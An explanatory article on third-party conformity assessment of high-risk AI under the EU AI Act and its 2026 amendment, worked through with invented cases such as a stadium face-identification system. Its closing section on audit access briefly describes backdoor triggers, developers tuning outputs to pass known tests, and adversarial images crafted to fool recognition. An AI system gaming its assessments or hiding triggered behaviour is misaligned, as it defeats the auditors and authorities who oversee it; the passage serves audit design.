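# Third-party auditing and certification of high-risk AI systems on the model of the EU AI Act

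## What do audit, certification and conformity assessment mean in the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It sorts AI systems by the risk they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights. The European Commission's online overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The highest covers nine banned practices, such as social scoring. High-risk systems must meet strict requirements, limited-risk systems have lighter duties, mostly of disclosure, and the Act leaves the rest largely unregulated. The law entered into force on 1 August 2024 as *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). In July 2026, before the high-risk rules had taken effect, the EU amended them with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

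The provider of a high-risk AI system must show that the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it or putting it into service in the EU. The Act calls this procedure conformity assessment. The provider is the company or public body that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The organisation that uses the system, such as a bank that scores loan applicants with it, is the deployer. Many providers may do the assessment alone, which the Act calls internal control. Some systems need third-party auditing and certification, in which an independent body takes part in the assessment.

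### Who does the checking, and what they check

*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition of conformity assessment from a 2008 EU regulation. The definition covers any demonstration of whether a product, process, service, system, person or body fulfils specified requirements, and it does not specify who must carry out the demonstration.

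If the firm that built a new passenger lift in an office block checks it, the check is a first-party assessment. If the owner of the building sends an engineer to check the lift before paying, that is a second-party assessment. A third-party assessment comes from an inspection body that has no interest in the lift as seller or user. The three checkers might take the same measurements, but they differ in what they stand to lose from a bad result. For an AI system that reads X-rays, they would be the provider's own engineers, a hospital that tries the system on its own scans before buying, and a body independent of both.

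The terms for these checks are easy to confuse because one assessment often involves several of them. Testing measures how something performs. For example, an engineer loads the lift car to its limit to see whether the brake holds. Auditing examines how an organisation works, so an auditor visits the lift factory, reads its inspection records and asks staff whether they follow the written procedures. Certification is a third party's written statement that the lift, or the factory's way of working, meets stated requirements. In accreditation, a national accreditation body examines an inspection body and formally finds it competent and impartial. Accreditation applies to the inspection body, not the lift, and does not prove that the body inspected any particular lift thoroughly.

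Testing an AI system means running it on cases with known answers and counting its mistakes. An audit looks at how the provider gathered its data, who approved the release and what happens to complaints. Because a provider can do well on one and badly on the other, the Act's procedure for outside assessment covers both the provider's quality management system (its documented rules, roles and procedures for building, testing and monitoring its systems) and the technical documentation, a file from which an assessor can judge the AI system itself. The Act uses the word "audit" mainly for the outside body's periodic checks that the provider still follows its quality management system. The term is wider in general use, where a third-party audit is any examination by a body independent of both provider and deployer.

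A conformity assessment body is an organisation that tests, inspects, audits or certifies. It can certify under an EU law only after a member state has designated it for that law and notified the European Commission, the EU's executive. It is then called a notified body.

### The product-safety scheme behind the Act

The drafters of the AI Act took this system from EU product law. Since 2008 the EU has written its rules for toys, lifts, pressure vessels and many other goods on a common template, the New Legislative Framework. According to the European Commission (2025), 30 legal acts are now aligned with it. The drafters chose this model because many AI systems end up inside products that already need a safety assessment, and as Jacobs and colleagues recount, the Commission wanted from an early stage to avoid putting manufacturers through a second one.

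Under the scheme, the law states only essential requirements, which describe a result, such as that a lift door must not crush anyone. Standards bodies supply the technical detail, such as how hard a closing door may push and how to measure it. A standard becomes a harmonised standard when the Commission has requested it and published its reference in the EU's Official Journal. Manufacturers may prove safety in some other way, but if they follow the standard, authorities presume that the product meets the requirements it covers. This is called a presumption of conformity. The AI Act contains the same rule, as the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) explains, though most of the standards for high-risk AI are still unfinished.

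Next the manufacturer compiles the technical documentation, completes the conformity assessment, signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking found on most chargers and toys. The marking is the manufacturer's own statement that the product meets the applicable EU laws, though shoppers often read it as an official seal of approval. Many products carry it without any outside examination. Once the product is on sale, national market surveillance authorities can inspect it and order its correction or withdrawal.

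Where the risk is higher, the law requires a notified body to take part. The framework gives legislators eight standard procedures, called modules A to H. Under module A, the manufacturer carries out the whole procedure. Under module H, a notified body assesses and monitors the manufacturer's whole quality system. Under other modules, it examines a specimen or each finished unit. Some modules have variants, so a legislator can tighten the check for a riskier product without moving to a much heavier procedure. Jacobs and colleagues note that the AI Act's own procedure for outside assessment largely mirrors a variant of module H. Medical devices are an exception to the template, and their own regulations set out the procedures.

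The EU institutions disagree on how well the framework works. The European Parliament (2025) credited it in a resolution with making product law more consistent and efficient, and called it an effective tool for competitiveness. Later that year the European Commission opened a consultation on revising it, partly to "better address the inadequate practices of notified bodies", on which the AI Act also relies. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes the revision as part of a package with the working name "European product act", which also includes reviews of the rules on standardisation and market surveillance.

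Conformity assessment may suit product safety better than fundamental rights, which the AI Act also uses it to protect. An inspector can check with a force gauge whether a lift door pushes too hard, but has no similar instrument for checking whether recruitment software treats applicants fairly.

### How an AI system becomes high-risk

Article 6 of the Act provides two routes, one through existing product law and one through a list of sensitive uses.

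The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two conditions for the product route. The AI system must be a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of one, and those laws must require a third-party conformity assessment of the product. An AI system counts as a safety component if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. One of the Commission's examples is lift software that times the doors and detects obstacles. It may be intended only to keep the lift running efficiently, but it is a safety component because people could be hurt if it malfunctions. A system that recommends music in a connected toy is not a safety component.

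The Digital Omnibus slightly narrowed this route. AI used solely for convenience, performance optimisation or quality control unrelated to safety no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A product also does not qualify if it needs third-party assessment only for reasons such as radio interference that poses no danger to people.

Annex I of the AI Act has two sections. The Act's requirements apply directly to AI in the products covered by Section A, which include lifts, toys, medical devices and pressure equipment. Section B covers sectors such as cars and civil aviation, where the EU is to write corresponding requirements into each sector's own law. The Digital Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The AI requirements for a vision system that halts an industrial robot when someone steps too close will therefore come from machinery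 law, which the Commission must amend so that they apply by 2 August 2028.

Jacobs and colleagues, who work at Germany's national accreditation body, object to how the product route classifies AI as high-risk. The classification depends on whether older law requires an outside check of the product, and that law was written with hazards such as gas, pressure or moving parts in mind. They argue that the resulting classification does not adequately account for risks specific to AI. The objection seems sound, because the same kind of image-recognition software can be high-risk in one product but not in another, for reasons unrelated to how the software behaves.

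The other route depends on how the system is used, regardless of the product. *Annex III* lists eight areas and the high-risk uses within each.

| Area | Examples of listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people remotely; categorising them by sensitive characteristics; recognising emotions |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic, digital infrastructure, and water, gas, heating or electricity supply |
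| Education and vocational training | Deciding admissions; evaluating learning outcomes; detecting cheating in tests |
| Employment and workers' management | Filtering job applications; decisions on promotion or dismissal; monitoring performance |
| Essential private and public services | Eligibility for benefits; credit scoring; pricing of life and health insurance; prioritising emergency calls |
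| Law enforcement | Polygraphs; weighing the reliability of evidence; assessing the risk of reoffending |
| Migration, asylum and border control | Assessing the risk posed by a person entering the EU; examining asylum and visa applications |
| Justice and democratic processes | Helping courts to interpret facts and law; influencing how people vote |

The list excludes systems that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be, systems that detect financial fraud, and tools that handle the logistics of a political campaign.

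A system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence a decision. Article 6 accepts four grounds: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work that a human has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or does preparatory work for an assessment. However, a listed system that profiles individuals is always high-risk. The provider decides whether its system is exempt. It must document its reasons, register the system in an EU database and show the documentation to authorities on request, but it needs no prior approval. A provider that wrongly exempts its system therefore avoids conformity assessment, at least until an authority notices. The European Commission was due to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026, but its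 *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared on 19 May.

### What a high-risk system must satisfy

Annex III systems and those in Section A of Annex I face the same core requirements, in Articles 9 to 15 of the Act:

- **Article 9, risk management:** the provider identifies, evaluates and reduces foreseeable risks throughout the system's life.
- **Article 10, data governance:** training, validation and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.
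- **Article 11, technical documentation:** the provider draws up the file described in Annex IV and keeps it current.
- **Article 12, record-keeping:** the system automatically logs events while it runs.
- **Article 13, transparency:** deployers receive instructions that let them interpret and use the output properly.
- **Article 14, human oversight:** people can monitor the system, disregard its output and stop it.
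- **Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity:** the system performs at an appropriate level and withstands errors and attacks.

The quality management system is a separate duty under Article 17 because it concerns the provider as an organisation. None of the seven articles contains a numerical pass mark, so the definition of "appropriate" accuracy for a system that grades exams has to come from a standard, a provider or an assessor.

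The list may still get shorter for products in Section A. The Digital Omnibus requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where existing product law already protects people equally well, so that the overlapping AI Act requirements can no longer apply.

### When the rules apply

The requirements do not bind anyone yet. Under the original Act, they would have applied to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2027. *Chapter III*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's online copy of the provisions, still shows the 2027 date. The Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the requirements by 16 months for Annex III systems, to 2 December 2027, and by 12 months for Annex I systems, to 2 August 2028.

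In the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, the European Union attributes the delay to the late arrival of standards and of the common specifications and guidance that might have replaced them. It adds that member states were slow to set up the national authorities and the conformity assessment framework. According to the recitals, keeping the old dates would have jeopardised the effective application of the rules and risked raising costs more than the timetable justified.

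The rules on notified bodies were not postponed and have applied since 2 August 2025, so member states can already designate assessors. But until December 2027, no provider has to put a system through the Act's conformity assessment, and evidence on how well such assessments work has to come from other fields and countries.

Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply get a grace period, which covers each product model rather than each unit. If a provider has lawfully sold or put into service a single unit before the relevant date, it may keep selling identical units without any assessment until it significantly changes the design. This gives providers a reason to release a system before the deadline and then leave its design alone, even though the software might need improving. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August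 2030, even if the design has not changed.

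## Which high-risk systems must an outside body assess?

Most of the high-risk uses in Annex III do not require assessment by an outside body. Article 43 of the Act assigns each high-risk system to an assessment procedure based on whether an EU product law covers the system, whether it is biometric and which standards its provider has applied. The number of people affected does not change the procedure for Annex III systems.

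### How Article 43 sorts systems

A provider must check product law first. If a law in Section A of Annex I covers the system, the provider follows that law's conformity assessment procedure, which also covers the AI Act's requirements. Since the Digital Omnibus, this applies even if the system is also listed in Annex III. For example, software that sorts emergency department patients by urgency is listed in Annex III and may also be a medical device. Under Annex III alone, the provider would use internal control, but medical device law may require assessment by a notified body.

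Apart from systems in the Section B sectors, which have their own rules, the remaining high-risk systems are those in Annex III, where the area of use determines whether an outside body must assess them. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of systems under points 2 to 8 (every area except biometrics) must follow internal control under Annex VI, which involves no notified body. A provider can still pay an outsider for an opinion, but that opinion has no formal role in the procedure.

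Biometrics, point 1 of the list, is treated differently. The provider may choose between internal control and an assessment by a notified body under Annex VII, but only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission can adopt when standards are missing. The notified body becomes compulsory in four situations:

- Neither harmonised standards nor common specifications exist.
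- The provider has applied the standard only in part, or not at all.
- Common specifications exist in place of the missing standards, but the provider has not applied them.
- The Commission has published the standard with a restriction. Here the notified body is compulsory only for the restricted part.

Every provider of a biometric system will need an outside assessment if no standards or common specifications for such systems are available when the rules start to apply on 2 December 2027. Once they are available, a provider that follows them in full can assess itself, so outside assessments of biometric systems could become rare.

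### A CV screener, a face-identification system and a medical device

Suppose a program scores job applicants and passes the best 20 to a recruiter. The Act lists filtering job applications as a high-risk use under employment. Systems that only perform preparatory tasks can be exempt, but this program probably does not qualify, even though the recruiter makes the final decision. The law firm Cuatrecasas, summarising the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, reports that a system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation cannot count as preparatory. Scoring people on their experience and likely performance is also profiling, which rules out any exemption. The program must therefore meet all the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, but its provider alone decides whether it does, and nobody outside the company has to see the technical documentation before the program is used.

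A system of cameras that picks out banned supporters in a football stadium is a remote biometric identification system. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act, defines this as a system that identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. The definition doesn't cover a gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photograph, because the gate only verifies a claimed identity. Without standards to follow, the provider of the stadium system must have a notified body assess it, and may choose any notified body.

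If the provider sells the same software to the police, or to an immigration or asylum authority, a market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body. For the EU's own institutions, that authority is the European Data Protection Supervisor. A provider may still avoid outside assessment of these systems by choosing internal control, if full standards exist and it applies them.

The third system marks suspected tumours on X-rays. EU law sorts medical devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III according to their purpose and risk, and the manufacturer of a device in class IIa or above needs a notified body. Diagnostic software falls into class III if the decisions it informs could cause death or irreversible harm. The notified body can assess a class III manufacturer's quality management system and technical documentation, or it can examine a specimen of the device while the manufacturer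 adds a procedure for verifying the finished products. From 2 August 2028, the assessment must cover the AI Act's requirements in both cases. If the software were in class I, its manufacturer could normally assess it without a notified body, and the product route would not make it high-risk.

### How older product laws decide

Jacobs and colleagues tabulated the procedures open to manufacturers for each category of product under the Section A laws. They found that each of the eight standard modules was available for at least one product, but the variant of module H that resembles the AI Act's outside assessment was available only for lifts and cableways. Manufacturers of many other products can choose a procedure in which the notified body examines a specimen or a finished unit but does not audit the quality management system.

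Because high-risk status depends on whether the product's own law makes an outside check compulsory, the same table also shows which products the AI Act's requirements reach. A selection from it looks like this:

| Product | Procedure under its own law | Is AI that serves as a safety component high-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Lifts | Notified body, by several routes | Yes |
| Gas appliances made in series | Notified body examines a specimen, with further checks on production | Yes |
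| Toys | Manufacturer alone if it applies harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body examines a specimen | Yes, on the reading that the Digital Omnibus supports |
| Protective equipment, category I | Manufacturer alone | No |
| Protective equipment, categories II and III | Notified body examines a specimen | Yes |
| Medical devices, most of class I | Manufacturer alone | No |
| Medical devices, classes IIa, IIb and III | Notified body | Yes |
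| Custom-made medical devices, except class III implants | Manufacturer alone | No |

The last row shows the gap that most worries Jacobs and colleagues. Manufacturers build custom-made devices to a written prescription for a single patient. Medical device law relies on other safeguards for these devices and exempts them from third-party assessment, even in the higher risk classes, unless they are class III implants. AI in an exempt device is therefore not high-risk under the product route. Its manufacturer avoids both the outside check and the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on data, accuracy and human oversight. One of the paper's examples is custom-made software that informs treatment decisions where a mistake could kill the patient.

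Jacobs and colleagues think the legislators probably did not intend this, and they call for an urgent correction. The Digital Omnibus did not correct it, because it kept the test of compulsory third-party assessment in Article 6 and added no fallback for products that are considered dangerous under their own product law but are exempt from an outside check. A custom-made device can still be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, but few medical uses are.

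The amendments made the high-risk category smaller for radio equipment. As the table shows, manufacturers of radio equipment can always assess the basic requirements, including health and safety, themselves. They need a notified body only for certain other requirements, such as efficient use of the radio spectrum, and only if they have not fully applied the standards. The Digital Omnibus disregards outside checks unrelated to health and safety, so it appears to take most radio equipment out of the product route.

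The Commission does not seem inclined to read the category more broadly. According to the law firm William Fry, its draft guidelines treat classification as proportionate, targeted and safety-based, and confirm that the AI Act does not extend a product law to products it did not already cover.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed for products

Jacobs and colleagues also objected that a notified body could leave out half of the assessment. The original Article 43(3) required it to examine the AI system's technical documentation, but to assess the quality management system only if the law governing the product required this. If a manufacturer chose a specimen examination followed by its own production checks, no outsider would have looked at how it managed its data, releases or complaints.

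The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal created the opposite problem by adding the quality management system but deleting the references to the technical documentation. Under module H, where the notified body approves a quality system, a product could have passed without any outside examination of the AI. Jacobs and colleagues argued that an adequate assessment needs both the quality management system and the technical documentation.

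The paper appeared on 17 July 2026, a week before the final regulation was published in the Official Journal, and dealt with the original Act and the proposal. Under the new Article 43(3) in the adopted regulation, the assessment must cover the quality management system, and the passages of Annex VII on technical documentation apply again. The passage on surveillance also applies again, so the notified body must keep checking the quality management system after approving it. The European Union calls the change a technical correction in the recitals, but manufacturers used to specimen examinations will face a new kind of audit. They can include the AI rules in the quality system they already run under product law.

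The quality check could shrink again, because the Commission must identify overlaps with product law by August 2027, including any that involve the duty to have a quality management system.

Some product laws, such as the toy directive, let a manufacturer skip assessment by a notified body if it has applied harmonised standards. A strict reading of Article 6 suggests that the AI in such a manufacturer's toy is not high-risk, because the toy does not need a third-party assessment. Jacobs and colleagues argued that it is high-risk, because Article 43 contains a special condition for these manufacturers that would be pointless if their AI were never high-risk.

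The Digital Omnibus supports their reading. It refers to products that contain high-risk AI and still qualify for the route based on standards, and it confirms that high-risk status does not by itself force a manufacturer to use a notified body. However, the manufacturer may still assess the toy without one only if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements in Articles 9 to 15.

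Until those standards exist, the new wording leaves it unclear whether some manufacturers must use a notified body. For example, a toy might meet every toy standard and use AI to stop its motor when a finger gets caught. Under the condition, its manufacturer must use a notified body because there is no AI standard to apply. But another sentence in the same paragraph says that manufacturers need not choose a third-party procedure "only because the product includes a high-risk AI system". The condition should prevail, since it would otherwise have no effect, but a manufacturer could dispute this.

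The narrower definition of a safety component also reduces the number of AI systems that a notified body will assess. Under the recitals, a system does not serve a safety function merely because it is part of a regulated product. The provider makes the first judgement about this too, so the outcome may depend on how carefully it considers what a malfunction could cause.

**Machinery.** Machinery is now in Section B, so machinery law, not Article 43, determines who assesses a robot. That law already requires a notified body for safety functions that rely on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". According to the table by Jacobs and colleagues, the manufacturer can choose a specimen examination combined with its own production checks, an examination of each unit, or approval of its full quality system. Only the last includes an audit of the quality management system.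 The AI requirements that the Commission must add to machinery law include one on quality management, but the Digital Omnibus does not change the three assessment procedures. Manufacturers of industrial robots may therefore still be able to choose a procedure without that audit, a gap that the new Article 43(3) closes for lifts.

**The Commission's role.** The Digital Omnibus also makes the Commission responsible for some assessments before sale. The Commission's AI Office becomes the only supervisor for two groups of AI systems. The first is systems built on a general-purpose AI model, such as the models behind chatbots, where the same company or corporate group developed both the model and the system. The second is systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine. If a high-risk system in either group needs a third-party assessment, the AI Office is responsible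 for that assessment. The Commission must entrust the work to notified bodies acting on its behalf.

This will probably affect few systems. The first group excludes AI in Annex I products, and uses under points 2 to 8 of Annex III need only internal control. That leaves mainly biometrics, such as an emotion-recognition service that a developer builds on its own model. In these cases, the Commission appears to select the notified body, although the provider pays that body directly. The Commission can immediately take the task away from a body that performs it badly.

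### The dispute over self-assessment

In *Recital 125*, an explanatory paragraph of the Act that the European Commission has published online, the legislators accept that the complexity and risks of high-risk AI make outside assessment important. They still limit it, "at least in an initial phase", because professional certifiers have their experience in product safety and systems unrelated to products pose different kinds of risk.

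An engineer who has certified boilers for 20 years is not obviously qualified to judge whether an exam-grading system treats pupils fairly. Capacity is also a concern, because member states have been slow to set up the framework for conformity assessment. If every provider of recruitment, credit-scoring and exam-grading software had to find a notified body by December 2027, many might wait a long time for a certificate from an assessor with little relevant experience.

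The requirements are the same under internal control. The provider of the CV screener must meet the same articles as the provider of the stadium cameras, and a market surveillance authority can demand its documentation. Jacobs and colleagues point out that a CE marking does not protect a company against product liability, so a careless assessment can cost it money later.

Jacobs and colleagues first object to the timing of internal control. Under Annex VI, the provider checks its quality management system once, before release, and the annex has no equivalent of the continuing surveillance under Annex VII. They consider this inadequate for systems that keep learning, and for "black-box" systems whose behaviour is hard to predict from an inspection. Such systems may get worse or more biased in use. A single check cannot show whether the provider will notice and respond, and a written procedure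 for doing so proves little until someone has seen the provider follow it.

The provider also has an interest in the result. A finding that the CV screener disadvantages older applicants would delay its sale, and the assessors work for the company selling it. Market surveillance is meant to catch what they miss, but it works less well for this sort of harm. A lift failure leaves an accident to investigate, whereas a rejected applicant usually sees only an email and cannot compare their score with anyone else's. A faulty system could assess thousands of people before an authority had any reason to investigate.

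These objections seem stronger than the official reasons, at least in the long term. The legislators argue that certifiers are not ready, which becomes less persuasive as certifiers gain experience. But they can hardly gain experience with recruitment or credit scoring systems if they never assess any. The codes that the Digital Omnibus introduced for designating notified bodies reinforce this problem, because they cover AI in Section A products and three kinds of biometric system, but none of the other uses in Annex III.

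This does not mean that every listed system should go to a notified body. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars object to leaving outside assessment to private bodies under contract to the providers. If those bodies missed the same faults as the providers, wider certification would add cost and give misleading assurance.

The Commission may change the default without new legislation. Article 43(6) lets it extend the procedure in Annex VII, or parts of it, to the uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III. It could, for example, require an outside audit of the quality management system for recruitment software but let the provider check the technical documentation itself. It must first consider how well internal control prevents or reduces risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the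 member states' governments, can block the change within three months, or six if either extends the period.

The Commission holds this power for five years from 1 August 2024, with automatic renewal unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The first period ends only 20 months after the rules begin to apply to Annex III systems. By then the Commission may know little about how well internal control works, because no outside body routinely reads the assessments. It will rely on reports of serious incidents and on what the market surveillance authorities find, which depends on how many files they request.

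## How does a third-party assessment proceed?

Annex VII of the Act sets out the steps of an assessment by a notified body, and Annex VI sets out the steps of internal control. Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy shows no change to either annex. This section uses an invented case because no provider has to undergo an Annex VII assessment before December 2027.

Suppose a company sells a system to football clubs that checks visitors against a list of 3,000 people banned from the ground. Cameras at the turnstiles photograph each face. A neural network, software that has learned from examples, turns the photograph into a string of numbers and compares it with the strings for the banned people. If the similarity between two strings passes a set threshold, an alert with both photographs appears on a steward's tablet, and the steward decides whether to stop the visitor. The system can miss a banned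 person or flag an innocent one. A lower threshold means fewer misses but more false alerts. The company has no harmonised standards to follow, so it goes to a notified body.

### The application

The company submits two applications, one for approval of its quality management system and one for a certificate for the technical documentation of the stadium system. The first lists every AI system the company builds under that quality management system and includes the technical documentation for each. If the company also built a system that helps casinos recognise barred gamblers, it would have to submit the documentation for that system too. The first application also includes the company's written procedures and an explanation of how it keeps them effective.

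The provider must also declare in writing that it has not submitted the same application to another notified body. Otherwise it could apply to several at once and use the most lenient decision.

The assessment may take a long time. Spain's AI supervisory agency reports that medical devices there have taken 6 to 12 months on average from application to approval, and lately up to 18 (AESIA, 2025). Notified bodies often turn an application away at the start because they can see the product will fail, and accept it only once the manufacturer has corrected the obvious deficiencies. Small companies pay lower fees and may use a simplified form for the technical documentation.

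Internal control involves no application. A provider of recruitment software starts when it likes and need not tell anyone that it has started.

### The audit of the organisation

The notified body next decides whether the quality management system satisfies Article 17, which lists 13 things such a system must cover. These include data management, testing, risk management, the reporting of serious incidents and a statement of who is responsible for what.

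Annex VII does not prescribe the questions an assessor asks. At the stadium company, an assessor might ask who chose the training photographs, who is allowed to change the threshold, which test result would stop a release, and whether any result ever has. The assessor could also pick one complaint, such as one from a supporter whom stewards wrongly turned away, and trace it from the club's email to what, if anything, the engineers did about it.

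The notified body would have grounds to refuse approval if the sales team could lower the threshold for an impatient club without anyone testing the effect, or if the incident procedure named a manager who had left two years earlier. It must give the company its conclusions and its decision, with reasons. If the company later wants to change the approved procedures or add another AI system to the list, the notified body decides whether the approval still holds.

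Under Annex VI, the provider checks its own quality management system against Article 17. It does not have to give anyone a reasoned decision, but AESIA advises providers to document the whole procedure because a market surveillance authority may ask for the records.

### The examination of the system

The assessor then turns to the technical documentation. Annex IV of the Act specifies its contents, which for the stadium system would include:

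- the intended purpose, the software version and the cameras it runs with
- the main design choices and what the company trained the network to optimise
- where the training photographs came from, and how the company selected, labelled and cleaned them
- the test methods and logs, with reports that the responsible people have dated and signed
- accuracy overall and for the particular groups of people on whom clubs will use the system
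- foreseeable unintended outcomes, and the measures that let a steward interpret and override an alert
- cybersecurity measures and the plan for monitoring the system after sale

Because the company has no harmonised standard to cite, it must also describe in detail how it meets each requirement by other means.

Much of the work consists of comparing what the file claims with the place where the system will run. If the company measured accuracy on well-lit passport photographs, the assessor will want results for a wet evening in November, with hats and scarves. (How many people such a test needs, and what counts as accurate enough, belongs to the statistics of testing.)

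**Access to data.** Where relevant, the notified body gets "full access" to the training, validation and testing data, limited to what it needs for its task. The provider may grant this access remotely. The provider uses training data to train the network, validation data to help tune it, and testing data to measure the result. Access to all three lets the assessor check whether the same people appear in the training and testing photographs, which would make the system look better than it is. The assessor can also check whether the provider trained the system almost entirely on adult men when a third of the crowd are women and children.

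**Further tests.** The notified body may require more evidence or tests from the provider. If the provider's tests are still unsatisfactory, the notified body must carry out adequate tests itself. For example, it might put 20 of 200 volunteers on a mock list of banned people, send all 200 through the turnstiles after dark and count the system's mistakes.

**Access to the model.** Under Annex VII, the assessor may examine the training and trained models, including the relevant parameters (the numbers the network has learned), only under strict conditions. Access must be necessary for assessing conformity, and the assessor must have exhausted all other reasonable means, found them insufficient, and given reasons for the request. EU law on intellectual property and trade secrets continues to apply. In the stadium case, the assessor could easily justify a request if tests showed that false alerts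 were concentrated among women in headscarves and neither the data nor the company's engineers could explain why.

A provider using internal control examines the same kind of file and checks that its design process and its monitoring after sale match what the file describes. Its engineers have the best access of any assessor because they can inspect the data and the model at any time, but they are also the least independent.

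### The decision and the certificate

If the system meets the requirements, the notified body issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate". The certificate identifies the system, gives the conclusions of the assessment and states any conditions, for example that it is valid only for use with certain cameras and a minimum threshold. It lasts up to four years for a system listed in Annex III and up to five for AI in a product, and the notified body can extend it after a reassessment.

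The company then signs the declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking beside the notified body's identification number, and registers the system in the EU database with a copy of the certificate. The declaration must state that the system complies with data protection law. But the notified body has assessed only the AI Act's requirements, so a club that buys a certified system must still establish that it may lawfully scan its visitors' faces.

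If the system fails, the body must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. In the stadium case, the reasons might be missing test logs, no accuracy figures for women, or a tablet that shows the steward a red light without the two photographs. If the training data are unsuitable, the company must retrain the network before it applies again, and the refusal must explain what was wrong with the data.

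According to AESIA, a provider can appeal against a refusal or ask for a new assessment, but it can reapply only after changing the system or the documentation. It would also find it hard to hide the refusal from another notified body, because the body that refused must inform its national supervisory authority and the other notified bodies. This reporting duty does not expressly cover an application that a provider abandons because it expects a refusal, which looks like a gap.

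Internal control produces no certificate and can't end in a refusal. A provider that finds a fault decides whether to fix it before signing the declaration. Its CE marking carries no notified body's number, which is the only difference a buyer can see.

### Surveillance, suspension and appeal

After approving the company's quality management system, the notified body audits the company periodically and gives it a report. The company must let the auditors into the premises where it designs, develops and tests its AI systems. The auditors may also retest the certified system.

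In the second year, the auditors might find that the company no longer collects false-alert figures from the clubs, or they might rerun the turnstile test on the current software and get worse results. The company must tell the notified body about any change that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether the change needs a new assessment.

Annex VII does not specify how often audits take place or mention unannounced ones. Medical device law is stricter, with yearly follow-up audits and unannounced visits, according to AESIA. Annex VII also gives auditors a right to enter only the provider's premises. It does not entitle them to observe a system in use, for example at a stadium turnstile on match day, so they depend largely on what the provider's own monitoring has recorded.

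If the notified body finds that the system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, in proportion to the problem, unless the company corrects the fault by a deadline the body sets. A restriction might rule out evening matches until the company improves the system's performance in poor light. The body must give reasons, and an appeal procedure must be available. The Act does not specify who hears the appeal or how quickly. As with refusals, the notified body informs its supervising authority and the other notified bodies.

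Under internal control, only a market surveillance authority is in a position to object once the system is on sale.

### What each examination misses alone

If the notified body examined only the stadium system and found it accurate, the system could still get worse in use. Jacobs and colleagues mention skewed feedback as one cause. If the network learned from the stewards' decisions, and the stewards were quicker to stop young men, it could become steadily more biased against young men after passing every test. The notified body could not tell from examining the system whether anyone at the company was watching for this.

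An audit of the organisation alone has the opposite weakness. The company might follow its procedures exactly, with signed reports and a well-kept complaints log, and still sell a system that mistakes one brother for another. If its procedure prescribes testing on unsuitable photographs, every test that follows the procedure repeats that mistake.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe a more general version of the problem, which they call an abstraction error: an auditor reaches a correct finding about one part and wrongly treats it as a finding about the whole. They write about companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI, but the four forms they identify would all be possible at a stadium:

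- The assessor tests the standard product, while one large club runs a customised version.
- The software stays the same, but someone changes a setting such as the threshold, and the test results no longer describe what happens at the gate.
- Each component works well alone and the combination does not. An accurate network can still cause harm if stewards act on every alert without looking.
- The public side of the system is secure, but the company stores the clubs' lists of banned people on a poorly protected server.

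Doing both examinations makes these errors less likely, because the audit can reveal which versions and settings exist and the tests can then cover them. The errors are still possible, because the assessor works from a list of systems that the provider drew up.

### How far inside must an assessor see?

In 2024, outside audits of the leading AI models mostly consisted of putting questions to them and reading the answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) explains why this black-box access was not enough. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so rare failures stay hidden, such as those caused by a backdoor, a concealed trigger that makes a system misbehave. An outside test also cannot separate the network from the filters around it. A developer who knows the test can adjust the output for those cases without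 fixing the underlying flaw.

White-box access means full access to the model, including its parameters. The auditor can then calculate how each pixel of an image affects the result and use this to design an image that deceives the system. Casper and colleagues consider this much more effective for image recognition than an unguided search without such access. At the stadium, the auditor could use this method to find out whether a printed pattern on a scarf would hide a banned supporter from the cameras.

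They also recommend "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to documentation, source code, training data and the developer's own test results. This information helps an auditor decide where to look. For instance, if the company took its training photographs from one small group of people, the auditor knows which errors to test for.

Compared with these recommendations, Annex VII gives broad access to documents and data but limited access to the model. This may be adequate for many systems. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum needed for an informative audit, and notes that it has advantages deeper access does not replace. Queries give concrete evidence about the system under audit, work regardless of how it is built, and show how it would behave in practice. They also carry less risk of a leak. Most of what matters to a visitor at the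 turnstile is how often the system is wrong and about whom, and auditors can measure that with enough volunteers, without access to the model's internals.

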